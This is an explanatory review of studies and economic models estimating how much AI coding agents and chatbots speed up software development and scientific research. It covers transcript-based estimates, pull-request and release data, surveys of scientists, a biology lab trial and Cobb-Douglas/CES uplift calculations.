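### Time saved, estimated from transcripts

A coding agent's transcript contains everything the user typed and the agent did. Amy Deng at METR (2026) used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from January 2026 to estimate how much time seven of METR's technical staff saved.

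To measure time with AI, Deng counted the ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person was running several agents. To estimate time without AI, Deng had GPT-4o summarize what the agent had done. GPT-5 then used the summary and the code changes to estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed. The estimate had to exclude failed and abandoned work, as well as tasks that existed only because of the agent, such as configuring it. If someone typed messages in 12 windows (two hours) in a day, and GPT-5 estimated that the results would have taken eight hours by hand, the speedup for that day was 4x.

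The seven people's speedups ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. The person with the highest figure had at least 2.3 agents running at once on average, while the others had between 1.05 and 1.5.

Deng calls these figures a "soft upper bound" on the true productivity gain, partly because people use agents for extra work. In a sample of eight pull requests by one staff member, about 47% of the estimated manual time was for work that person would not have done without AI. The transcripts also leave out everything people do without an agent. Someone who spends four hours coding at 4x and four hours in meetings has a speedup of 2.5x for the day.

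GPT-5 probably overestimated the manual time as well. Its estimate was longer than the human one in most of the 34 cases where Deng had both. It tended to count work as successful when the user had given up on it without saying so, and METR's staff are faster at their own specialties than a generic engineer would be. When Deng asked several colleagues to estimate their own speedups, all of them gave lower figures than the estimates based on transcripts.

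The bound is soft because people might gain more from AI outside Claude Code. The ten-minute windows also cause errors in both directions, since a single short message counts as ten minutes and half an hour spent reading the agent's code without sending a message counts as nothing. Epoch AI, a research group, made a similar estimate for the engineers who build OpenAI's Codex and also treats the result as an upper bound.

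### A company that ordered twice as many pull requests

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company put no limit on the use of AI tools, so the researchers consider its results closer to a best case than an average one.

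The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. These totals do not show how much of the increase came from AI. Comparing AI users with non-users would not show it either, because early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues.

He and colleagues compared changes instead. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after starting to use AI, while colleagues whose AI use stays the same go from 20 to 22. The growth factors are 1.3x and 1.1x, so the estimated effect of AI is 1.3/1.1, or about 1.18x. This method controls for lasting differences between people and for anything that affects the whole company in the same month. It cannot separate the effect of AI from that of another change that begins just as someone adopts it, such as a decision to work harder.

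Developers opened about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and the gain grew as they used it more. At the usage level of April 2026, they opened 1.46 times as many as they would have without AI. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 and occurred among all developers at once, including those with no recorded AI use. Better models, AI reviewers or tools missing from the logs may have contributed. About a third of these apparent non-users had opened at least one pull request that the company labeled as AI-written. He and colleagues conclude that AI raised the company's output by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.09.

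The true gain may be smaller than the lower figure. Averaged over all the months since adoption, the researchers' preferred method gives a gain of 1.22x. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet started give 1.14x and 1.18x, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these two methods understate the gain because they attribute the general rise of early 2026 to the time period rather than to adoption.

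The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers were not splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target. The extra pull requests were probably real work, though wordier code may account for some of the added lines. Developers were active about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. Pull requests that fixed bugs grew faster than those that added features, and the researchers could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code. They also did not measure what the added code achieved.

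AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. This is consistent with METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed work on old projects.

Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, found a gain of similar size at Microsoft by comparing the same engineers in different weeks. They considered a trial impractical, partly because engineers who lost Copilot would have switched to another assistant. The 16,223 engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in weeks of heavy Copilot use than in weeks without it, for the same time spent coding and browsing the web.

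General busyness probably doesn't explain why engineers finish more when they use Copilot more. When an engineer used Copilot heavily, their teammates had only 1% to 2% more pull requests, and using AI in programs such as Word made almost no difference to an engineer's own output. But an engineer who knows exactly what to build in a given week may both use Copilot more and finish more, and records like these can't fully rule this out.

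### What happened to code review

At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1x but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5x, so each reviewer handled about twice as many on average.

| Share of pull requests | Before the rise | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
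| Reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |

Careful human review also became slower. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth used to take more than about 63 hours from first commit (a saved set of related changes) to merge. That threshold rose to a peak of about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall waiting times recovered because fewer changes went through careful human review.

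The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but developers revert a change only after someone notices a fault, and some faults take months to appear. Reverts also don't measure how hard the code will be to maintain, and the evidence on that is mixed. An earlier study by He and others found that Cursor sped up development of open-source projects in the short term but made their code more complex in the long term, while an experiment by Borg and colleagues found that AI-assisted code was no harder to extend.

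*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by DORA, Google's research program on software delivery, that AI adoption goes with faster but less stable delivery. An earlier DORA report, described in *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026), also found lower stability and suggested that AI leads teams to make larger changes at once. These survey results are correlations, and teams that adopt AI eagerly may take more risks in general.

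Organizations that develop AI show a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines the open-source repositories of 224 such organizations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with a trace of AI. This gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

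### From lines of code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined how much of the gain carried through from merged pull requests to released products, using the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers and Microsoft's records of Copilot use.

The researchers dated each developer's adoption of a tool from subscriptions, usage records or traces in public code, such as a configuration file for Claude Code. They then matched each adopter with a similarly active developer who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They used the earlier year because many apparent non-users in 2025 may have been using AI privately. For each pair, they compared how much each developer's output rose above its previous level. Their main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial burst of experimentation had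 passed.

People may adopt a tool because they are about to start a busy period, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro had no clear lasting effect. Adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was associated with a 23% increase in commits, though Docker may have caused some of that increase. Adopting AI agents that work under a developer's supervision was associated with a 109% increase, most of which would remain even after subtracting a bias as large as the whole Docker increase.

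| Output per developer | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | All AI tools combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | About +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | About +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | About +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | About +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | About +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | About +30% |

The last column adds the effect of agents that work unattended, except for releases, which those agents cannot publish. Its figures are sums of effects that the researchers estimated on different groups of people, including autocomplete users from 2022. They did not observe anyone going from no AI to 180% more commits.

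The averages also weight occasional and full-time programmers equally. Among the most active quarter of developers, the three effects on commits were 21%, 62% and 7%, which add up to 90%, half the headline figure.

The release figures cover only developers who had published releases before adopting the tool, about 12% of the agent users in the commit analysis. Some of the drop from commits to releases could therefore come from comparing different people. This difference probably doesn't explain much of the drop, because the researchers found the same drop among developers at different levels of activity.

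Apple's app store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Monthly releases also rose in Google's app store and the Chrome extension store, though less sharply. But the total downloads or ratings that each month's new releases received in their first three months did not rise in any of the stores.

The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues infer that the additional apps mostly fail to reach users. That is probably right, but if the number of new apps doubled over the same period, the number with at least ten ratings still rose by about a third.

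### Why so little of the gain reaches users

Demirer and colleagues think that human work limits the gain. They model software production as a chain of stages, each of which combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as checking and coordination. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A and people put the same effort as before into the next, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

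[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the previous stage's output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily that output can replace human effort. When σ is close to zero, a stage needs output and effort in fixed proportions, so extra code helps little without extra checking. The autocomplete results fit best with θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3.

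With these values, writing 3.28x as many lines leads to 1.55x as many files and, four stages later, 1.09x as many releases. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only 9.4%, compared with 9.1% for autocomplete.

This is more an illustration than a measurement, because the researchers fitted two parameters to five data points. The formula also holds human effort fixed at every later stage, although developers who save time writing code could spend it on reviewing and releasing. Agents can help with later stages too, and supervised agents raised the number of commits and pull requests by much more than the formula predicts.

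The records from He and colleagues' company are more direct evidence of a bottleneck because they show a queue forming at human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a debate between people who see human review as the obstacle to faster development and people who want humans to stay accountable at every step. Some companies, including OpenAI, have built systems that develop software with little or no human involvement. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports Demirer's less drastic suggestion of moving resources toward merging, releasing and maintaining software.

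Demand could also limit the gain. People have only so much time for new apps, so twice as many apps may compete for the same attention, even if the new ones are as good as earlier ones.

The benefit may also take time to appear. He et al. compare their results with the computer investments of the 1970s to 1990s, which paid off only after firms had reorganized work and trained people. Their company needed ten months to reach its target. But the average gain from adopting AI was 1.32x after three months, 1.27x after six and 1.41x after nine, so it did not grow steadily. The gain depended more on how much people used AI than on how long they had used it.

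Gains in output may depend more on better models than on practice. Demirer et al. found that the gain in commits among the first people to adopt Claude Code rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. He et al. found no extra gain for AI users after the same release, but too few of their developers were still working without AI for a precise comparison.

The case that agents' effects are delayed is stronger for the release and use of software than for earlier stages such as writing code. The effect of agents on releases built up gradually, and the app store data cover barely a year after agents became widely available. It also takes time for new products to find users and for developers to improve them in response to feedback.

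Some of the shrinkage may also come from what the researchers counted. Many projects publish releases on a fixed schedule, so developers using AI could add more features to each release without releasing more often. The app store figures exclude improvements to existing apps, and neither those figures nor the public GitHub data cover software that companies build for their own use.

There is fairly good evidence that human review limits the flow of code. The records don't show whether released apps get little use because they are poor, or because stores are crowded or discovery is slow. Following the apps released in 2025 for another year or two would help, because their use should catch up if discovery is just slow.

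## Evidence from scientific and machine learning research

METR's November 2026 pilot is the closest thing to a randomized trial of AI on machine learning research. It found a large improvement from one AI model to a newer one. Estimates of how much AI speeds up research overall come mostly from scientists' own impressions and economic models.

### One research task and two AI models

METR had the pilot's participants make a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a narrower set of data. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

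This design avoids the refusals and missing tasks that weakened METR's second trial with programmers, but it includes no comparison with people working without AI. Relative to that missing baseline, people with Fable 5 were 1.8x as fast at this task if Opus 4.6 made no difference, and about 2.7x as fast if Opus 4.6 already made people 1.5x as fast. The pilot's results are consistent with either case, though repeating it with each new model would show whether people keep getting faster.

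Because METR limited active human time rather than elapsed time, a model can look better on this measure by running longer on its own or using more computing power, neither of which the measure counts.

A ratio of times also doesn't show how much better the final script was, since the easiest improvements usually come first. Suppose people with the older model cut the script's running time to 22 minutes after 4.4 hours of work and to 20 minutes after eight hours. If people with the newer model reach 20 minutes after 4.4 hours, their speedup is 1.8x, but their script runs in only 9% less time than the other group's did after the same amount of work.

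The result comes from one task, and METR published it as a research note, a format it uses for unpolished, less-reviewed updates. Current models do best on tasks like this one, where a computer can check the goal. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So the 1.8x figure may not apply to the parts of research where people decide what is worth studying.

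### What scientists do with AI and what they say about it

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists whom OpenAI had given free access to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages about research. After about a third of requests, scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output. For the same kind of task, they did this more often when the request demanded more expertise.

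These follow-ups show that scientists still spend time on work they have handed over to AI, but not how much. The chat doesn't record when a scientist checks a calculation on paper, and a scientist who asks for a revision may just have had a new idea.

OpenAI also surveyed some of the scientists, who estimated that the same work, at the same quality, would have taken nearly twice as long without AI (EconoTimes, *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time*, 2026). The survey had 251 respondents, according to 许's *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Nature*. They thought that coding for research would take almost three times as long without AI, and coming up with ideas twice as long. About 45% said that having to check or correct ChatGPT's answers limited its value.

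This question is clearer than most because it includes the phrase "same quality". But even an accurate answer could overstate the gain in value, as in the earlier example of the researcher's dashboard.

The survey's most quoted result is that 98% of respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that 250 people imagined an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, then estimated when it would arrive with AI. According to 许, about half expected it three to six years sooner, which would be a speedup of 1.4x to 2.5x. These answers are forecasts, so they can't show whether AI has sped up any research so far.

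The respondents also liked AI enough to apply for the program. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts the productivity estimates because people are bad at judging their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are worse. The study's three authors all work for OpenAI, one as a contractor.

The program could still lead to much better evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* announced that the program had received more than 13,000 applications and would fill its first 10,000 places by lottery among eligible applicants. Researchers could later compare the publications of winners and losers, who should have been equally keen on AI. Some losers will have paid for AI themselves, which would shrink the difference, but researchers could use the correction that Cui and colleagues applied for developers who ignored their Copilot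 invitations to help account for this.

A Google survey, *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller gain. More than 600 scientists reported saving an average of nearly 7 hours a week with AI, most of which went into more research. If someone works 40 hours and AI saves 7, the same work would have taken 47 hours without AI, a speedup of about 1.2x. A 2x speedup over the whole week would mean saving 40 hours.

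Both surveys could be roughly right. A scientist who spends seven hours a week on tasks that AI makes twice as fast also saves seven hours, so OpenAI's respondents may have been thinking mainly of the work they did with ChatGPT. They may also use AI more heavily than the scientists in Google's survey, only about half of whom used it every day. A speedup from either survey is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the week it covers.

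### How Anthropic models the hours AI could save

Anthropic analyzed about 207,000 research sessions in *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which includes scenarios for how much AI could accelerate research. The sessions date from August and September 2026 and come from personal subscriptions, according to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the work.

Anthropic first sorted the sessions by field and task. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026) reports that Anthropic's catalogue of research lists 7,262 tasks in 34 disciplines. Anthropic could then compare what scientists use Claude for with how they spend their time. Data analysis takes up an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time but accounted for 33.7% of sessions in Claude's ordinary apps and 48.1% in Claude Code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*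 (2026).

The sessions could not show which activities matter most to the results of research or how well AI could in theory do each task, so Anthropic added a survey of 528 researchers on the first question and a language model's judgments on the second. Respondents ranked generating ideas and gathering data highest, although scientists used Claude relatively little for either. An economic model then converted this information into estimates of hours and research output.

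Johannes Hermle, Benjamin Jones and Lukas Althoff, the report's lead authors, estimate that AI could take over between 27% and 52% of the researcher hours in a new study if scientists used it to the full, with a median of 38%. Cutting time by 38% is a speedup of 1.6x, and cutting it by 52% is 2.1x. In their model, current AI roughly doubles research output in statistics and computer science, and output would be 15 to 16 times as high if AI did every step that isn't physical. If the 16-fold gain is treated simply as time saved, people would be left with about 6% of the original work. The lead authors present these figures as scenarios that depend on their assumptions, not as forecasts.

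The estimated time savings depend on a language model's assessment of what AI can do and on the assumption that scientists would use AI wherever it could help. Nobody timed similar studies with and without AI. A session can show that a biologist asked for help with a statistical test, but not how long the test would have taken by hand or whether the biologist used the answer.

Small changes to assumptions like these can make a large difference to the speedup. Suppose AI takes over 38 hours of a 100-hour study, for a speedup of 1.6x. If people have to spend 15 minutes checking AI's work for each of those hours, that adds 9.5 hours and lowers the speedup to 1.4x.

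The records offer some support for the capability scores. The highest-scoring fifth of tasks had two to four times as much Claude use as expected from their share of research time, while the lowest-scoring fifth, which includes most physical work, had almost none. The scores therefore seem to identify the tasks where scientists find Claude worth using, though this doesn't confirm how many hours it saves them. The pattern may also reflect who uses the tools. Computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers but accounted for 32.7% of the research sessions in Claude Code, according to 新智元, so much of the work classified as research in these records may closely resemble programming.

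Anthropic is also running a randomized experiment that could measure some of what the model assumes by giving social scientists access to Claude Code. Anthropic surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in early 2026 as a baseline and plans to publish the experiment's results later.

### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

A trial in the summer of 2025 tested whether AI helps untrained people do laboratory tasks they could not otherwise do, which matters for judging the risk of misuse. The organizers randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants had eight weeks to complete a series of basic tasks.

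*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports no significant difference between the AI and internet groups on its main outcome, completion of the core tasks. The completion rate was 5.2% in the AI group and 6.6% in the internet group, or roughly four people compared with five in groups of about 76.

So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a substantial benefit. By a standard calculation, a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raises the completion rate from 6.6% to about 22%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the organization that ran the trial, adds that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 steps. This suggests that AI helped a little, but the same people attempted all the steps, so a few capable participants could have raised the group's results on many of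 them.

The result surprised most of the biologists and experienced forecasters who had made predictions. They had reason to expect more because OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on written questions about solving problems in the experts' own specialties. As in METR's 2025 trial with programmers, experts overestimated how much AI would help people in practice. But this trial measured whether novices succeeded, not how fast anyone worked, and it tested models that are well over a year old. It provides very little evidence about how much AI speeds up experienced scientists today.

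Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, drew five lessons from it in a post for METR (2026):

- **Trials are slower than model releases.** AI companies released four new leading models while this trial was running. Righetti suggests running large trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests are still reliable.
- **Skilled staff are scarcer than money.** The trial cost $1.9 million, which is comparable to some written biology tests for AI, but it took four people more than a year of focused work. Once participants are in place, adding another AI model is easy.
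- **Trials with experts will be much harder.** Expert teams are more difficult to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define when the research is new.
- **Trials can mislead too.** They measure how well people use a model as well as what it can do, and 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although pictures might have helped the AI find problems. Righetti doesn't know whether trials overstate or understate the effect of AI outside them.
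- **Companies should build safeguards early.** Safeguards take months to develop, so it would be too late to start when a trial finds a danger.

The third lesson matters most for measuring speedups in research, because the work people most want to measure is new research by experts.

### The materials paper that MIT disowned

For about six months, economists thought they had such a study. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, described a large American company that had given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for finding new materials, supposedly introducing it to research teams in random order. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and product innovation rose by 17%. The paper also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled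 their output, while the weakest third gained little.

The paper quickly drew press coverage and citations, although no journal had published it, and the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised it publicly. Acemoglu and Autor later took concerns about it to MIT, which reviewed it internally. In May 2025 the university announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It did not publish the details of its review, citing student privacy.

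The 44% figure should no longer count as evidence for or against a gain of that size, because it comes from a paper with unreliable data. Some reviews and forecasts from late 2024 and early 2025 rely on it, and their conclusions may need to change.

The paper was attractive because it appeared to combine random assignment, professional scientists doing their normal work, and results that didn't depend on the scientists' own impressions. METR's pilot and the biology trial had random assignment but used set tasks, and the OpenAI and Google surveys relied on working scientists' own estimates. Even if its data had been sound, the paper would have measured a specialized tool for one field, so it could not have settled how much chatbots and coding agents help researchers in general.

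### Why research is harder to measure than programming

When a programmer finishes a task, colleagues can usually test and merge the code within days. Pull requests are a poor measure of value, but they are frequent and easy to count. A research project may produce one paper after two years, and it can take much longer to learn whether the paper mattered.

Failure is also harder to interpret in research than in programming. A programmer who doesn't fix a bug hasn't finished the job, but a scientist whose experiment fails may have ruled out an idea that would have wasted a year. Counting only positive results would leave out this progress, while counting every completed experiment would reward people for running easy ones.

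Researchers can also get faster while choosing worse questions, which measurements of time saved would not detect. The scientists in Google's survey reported a shift toward safer questions, and Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant whom 许 quotes, worries that people who use AI to find ideas will concentrate on the same popular topics.

One alternative is to count discoveries. METR's *Notes* list an August 2026 study in which Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records to look for faster discovery in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. These counts don't depend on people's estimates of their own speed. But discoveries can also become more frequent because more people are looking or have more computing power, and a simple count weighs minor and famous results equally.

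Speeding up one stage of work can also lengthen the queue at another, as it did in code review. The scientists in the Google survey reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to physical experiments and checking. If a laboratory can test only ten ideas a month and AI raises its supply from ten to twenty, the laboratory still tests ten, and it gains only from being able to choose the most promising ones.

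Machine learning research is easier to measure than most science because its experiments are programs and many produce a score. It also involves little physical work. But the experiments need computing power, and a shortage of it can slow researchers much as a shortage of laboratory time can.

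## Models that turn coding gains into research gains

In July 2026 Kwa published an economic model of how much coding agents speed up AI research as a whole. Starting from Anthropic's report of 8x as much merged code per contributor, Kwa concluded that researcher uplift from coding agents was probably above 2x. The algebra is correct, but the result depends on how useful the extra code is. Plausible discounts for this lower the uplift to between 1.6x and 2.1x.

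### From 8x the code to 2.8x the research

Besides code, research takes thinking, writing, planning experiments and talking to colleagues. Economists describe how such inputs combine with a production function, a formula that gives total output for any amount of each input. Kwa begins with the simplest common one, the Cobb-Douglas function:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

β is the share of working time that researchers spent on code before AI. The function raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. Because the two powers add to 1, doubling both inputs doubles output. If β is 0.5, doubling only the code multiplies output by about 1.41.

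Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked, and assumes that AI helps with nothing except code. Under this function, researchers do best by dividing their time as before, however fast coding becomes, so the amount of other work stays the same. If code output grows by a factor of M, then

researcher uplift = M^β = 8^0.5 = √8 ≈ 2.83

The uplift depends heavily on β. It would be exactly 2x for researchers who used to spend a third of their time on code, and 4.3x for those who spent 70%. Kwa keeps β fixed for simplicity but says a more thorough analysis should vary it.

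Kwa's researchers can get an uplift of 2.83x even though half of their 40-hour week still goes to other work, because they produce eight times as much code in the remaining 20 hours. If that code lets them test each idea more thoroughly, for example, the week can be worth more than two old ones. The speedup is limited to 2x if they only repeat the old week's work or have no use for the extra code, because the other work still takes 20 hours.

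### Why the answer barely depends on how well code replaces other work

Cobb-Douglas builds in one particular answer to how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. The CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") lets that answer vary:

research output = [β × code^ρ + (1 − β) × other work^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

σ is the elasticity of substitution, as in Demirer and colleagues' model of software production, but here it is between code and other work. When σ is below 1, code and other work are complements, so having more of one makes the other more valuable. They are substitutes when σ is above 1, and σ equals 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case.

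Kwa doesn't know σ for AI research and so tries a range of values. For each value, Kwa calculates how much faster coding must have become for researchers to produce 8x as much code, assuming they divide their time optimally.

| σ | Coding speedup needed | Coding hours in a 40-hour week | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No speedup is enough | – | – |
| 0.3 | 114x | 1.4 | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 7 | 2.75x |
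| 1 | 8x | 20 | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 33 | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 38 | 3.07x |

Suppose code is a poor replacement for other work, with σ at 0.5. When coding gets faster, researchers cut their coding time to about 7 hours a week and spend the other 33 hours on other work. To produce 8x as much code in about a third of the time, they must be coding 23x as fast. The extra code isn't worth much on its own, but the researchers have 1.65x as much time for other work.

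If code substitutes well for other work (σ = 2), researchers code for 33 hours a week and need only a 4.8x speedup to reach the same output. Each extra line is more valuable than in the previous case, but AI has sped up coding less. If coding had become very fast and extra code were also very valuable, researchers would have produced much more than 8x as much.

These effects cancel almost exactly because 8 is close to e², or 7.39, the multiple at which small changes in σ around 1 make no difference. The estimates would agree less at other multiples. If researchers produced 20x as much code, for example, values of σ between 0.5 and 2 would give uplifts from 3.4x to 6.0x. The estimates would also agree less if Anthropic had reported an 8x increase in coding speed instead of the amount of code, with uplifts from 2.2x to 4.5x over the same range of σ. Kwa therefore prefers to work from the amount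 of code.

At σ = 0, code and other work are perfect complements, so each piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding took no time, researchers could only double their other work, from 20 hours to 40, and so use only twice as much code. Anthropic's contributors merged 8x as much, so Kwa rules this case out. Kwa also considers values of σ below 0.5 unlikely, because researchers would have to code more than 23x as fast and spend less than 17% of their time coding.

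This reasoning assumes that researchers write only as much code as their research can use. Someone who already believes code and other work are strong complements could accept the same algebra and conclude that most of the extra code is surplus. Demirer and colleagues' study of software releases gives that view some support, since a σ of 0.25 fit their autocomplete data best. But their σ describes how code passes through successive stages before release while human effort stays fixed. Kwa's σ describes researchers who can move hours between activities, so the two values need not match.

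### What the extra code is worth

Kwa's basic calculation treats a line of code from 2026 as equal to one from 2024, although AI may write wordier code. The table applies Kwa's range for wordiness, from METR's 2025 trial, to the Cobb-Douglas calculation. It also adds the discounts suggested by Nate Rush, a METR researcher who worked on that trial.

| Discount | Code output after the discount | Researcher uplift |
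|---|---|---|
| None | 8x | 2.83x |
| Code 1.22x as long | 6.6x | 2.56x |
| Code 1.83x as long (central estimate) | 4.4x | 2.09x |
| Code 2.57x as long | 3.1x | 1.76x |
| Rush: code 1.5x as long, and half of it nearly worthless | 2.7x | 1.63x |

Taking the square root reduces the effect of each discount, but a total discount of 2x would still bring the uplift down to 2x. Kwa writes that an uplift below 2x would require very large effects from wordiness, useless code or badly spent time. That seems too strong, because the central estimate for wordiness alone accounts for most of that discount. Kwa thinks wordiness inflates the count by at most about 2x. If it does inflate the count by that much, any further discount for the other problems would bring the uplift below 2x.

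AI probably also speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, so the extra lines may be less valuable on average. To account for this, Kwa's second model treats the two kinds as complements and assumes the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If researchers used to split their coding time equally between the two kinds, 8x as many lines implies that low-stakes code became 22.6x as fast to write and high-stakes code 2.8x. The total value of the code then rises by 6.2x, and researcher uplift is 2.49x.

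The model gives 2.33x to 2.66x when low-stakes code took up 30% to 90% of coding time before AI, or 1.84x to 2.08x if code is also 1.83x as long. The cube root is an assumption, and in a more extreme case AI would speed up a small amount of low-stakes code enormously and do almost nothing for the rest. Kwa finds this case implausible because people now write very little code by hand and METR's survey respondents reported gains of around 2x. But people may hand over high-stakes code just because it is less effort, and the survey has the usual weaknesses of self-reports.

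Kwa suggests that code nobody would have written without AI might be 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code, and argues for a minimum of 4%. Most people at METR get a speedup of less than 25x on such code. If they choose to spend an hour on it instead of on core code, what they produce should be worth at least as much as an hour of core code written by hand. Code that would have taken 25 hours by hand is therefore worth at least one hour of core work, or 4% of its apparent value. If half of Anthropic's 8x were code of this kind, worth 4% to 20% as much as the rest, researcher uplift would be 2.0x to 2.2x.

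Kwa warns against discounting the value of extra code twice, because that value already falls rapidly in the CES function when σ is low. A further discount makes sense only if people write more marginal code than the function predicts.

Another estimate that METR examined has a similar weakness. Tamkin and McCrory calculated in 2025 that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by around 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%, a 5x speedup. Under Cobb-Douglas assumptions, the gain is roughly 0.11 × ln(5). METR objects that the 5x describes the requests people bring to Claude, while the 11% covers whole categories of work, such as preparing memos and reports. If people shift toward the requests that AI handles fastest, the speedup on those requests can be very high even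 if the gain in value is tiny. Anthropic's count of merged lines can't rule out the same shift within coding.

Rush agrees that a researcher uplift of 2x is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from one metric. After discounting for wordiness and low-value code, Rush estimates the true increase at "closer to 2.5x more real code". Rush also worries more about whom the 8x figure covers. Kwa presents the note as a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with.

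Anthropic has the data to settle part of this dispute. It could sample code written by people and by AI, remove every line the program doesn't need, and compare what remains. Judging how much the remaining code contributes to research would be harder.

### How researchers use their time, and who they are

Kwa's model assumes that researchers divide their time to get the most research done. They may instead code more because it has become fun, or because their company encourages it. Suppose Anthropic found that its researchers now spend 28 hours of a 40-hour week coding, up from 20. If that is the best use of their time, σ is about 1.5 and the uplift is 2.86x. But σ could be 1, in which case 20 hours of coding would still be best and they code more because they enjoy it. They would then do only 60% as much other work as before, and the uplift would be √(8 × 0.6), or 2.2x. Records of working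 hours would not show which explanation is right.

Developers in the 2025 trial misjudged how much AI helped them, which makes it more plausible that researchers divide their time badly. Kwa attributes the developers' error partly to inexperience with AI, which would not apply at Anthropic, but the trial found few signs that practice helped. Kwa also expects this problem to grow as AI gives people more help, whereas wordiness should inflate the count by a more constant factor.

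The model's answer is also too high when it is applied to a group's average and some people's output has grown more than others'. Suppose ten researchers used to write equal amounts of code, and now nine of them write 4x as much and one writes 44x. Their average is 8x, which the model converts to an uplift of 2.83x. Calculated separately, nine have an uplift of 2x and one has 6.6x, for an average of about 2.5x.

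Anthropic's 8x figure also covers everyone who contributes code, including product engineers. Kwa notes that the gains would speed up research less if they were concentrated in jobs outside research. Gains for engineers who build research infrastructure would still help research, because researchers depend on that work.

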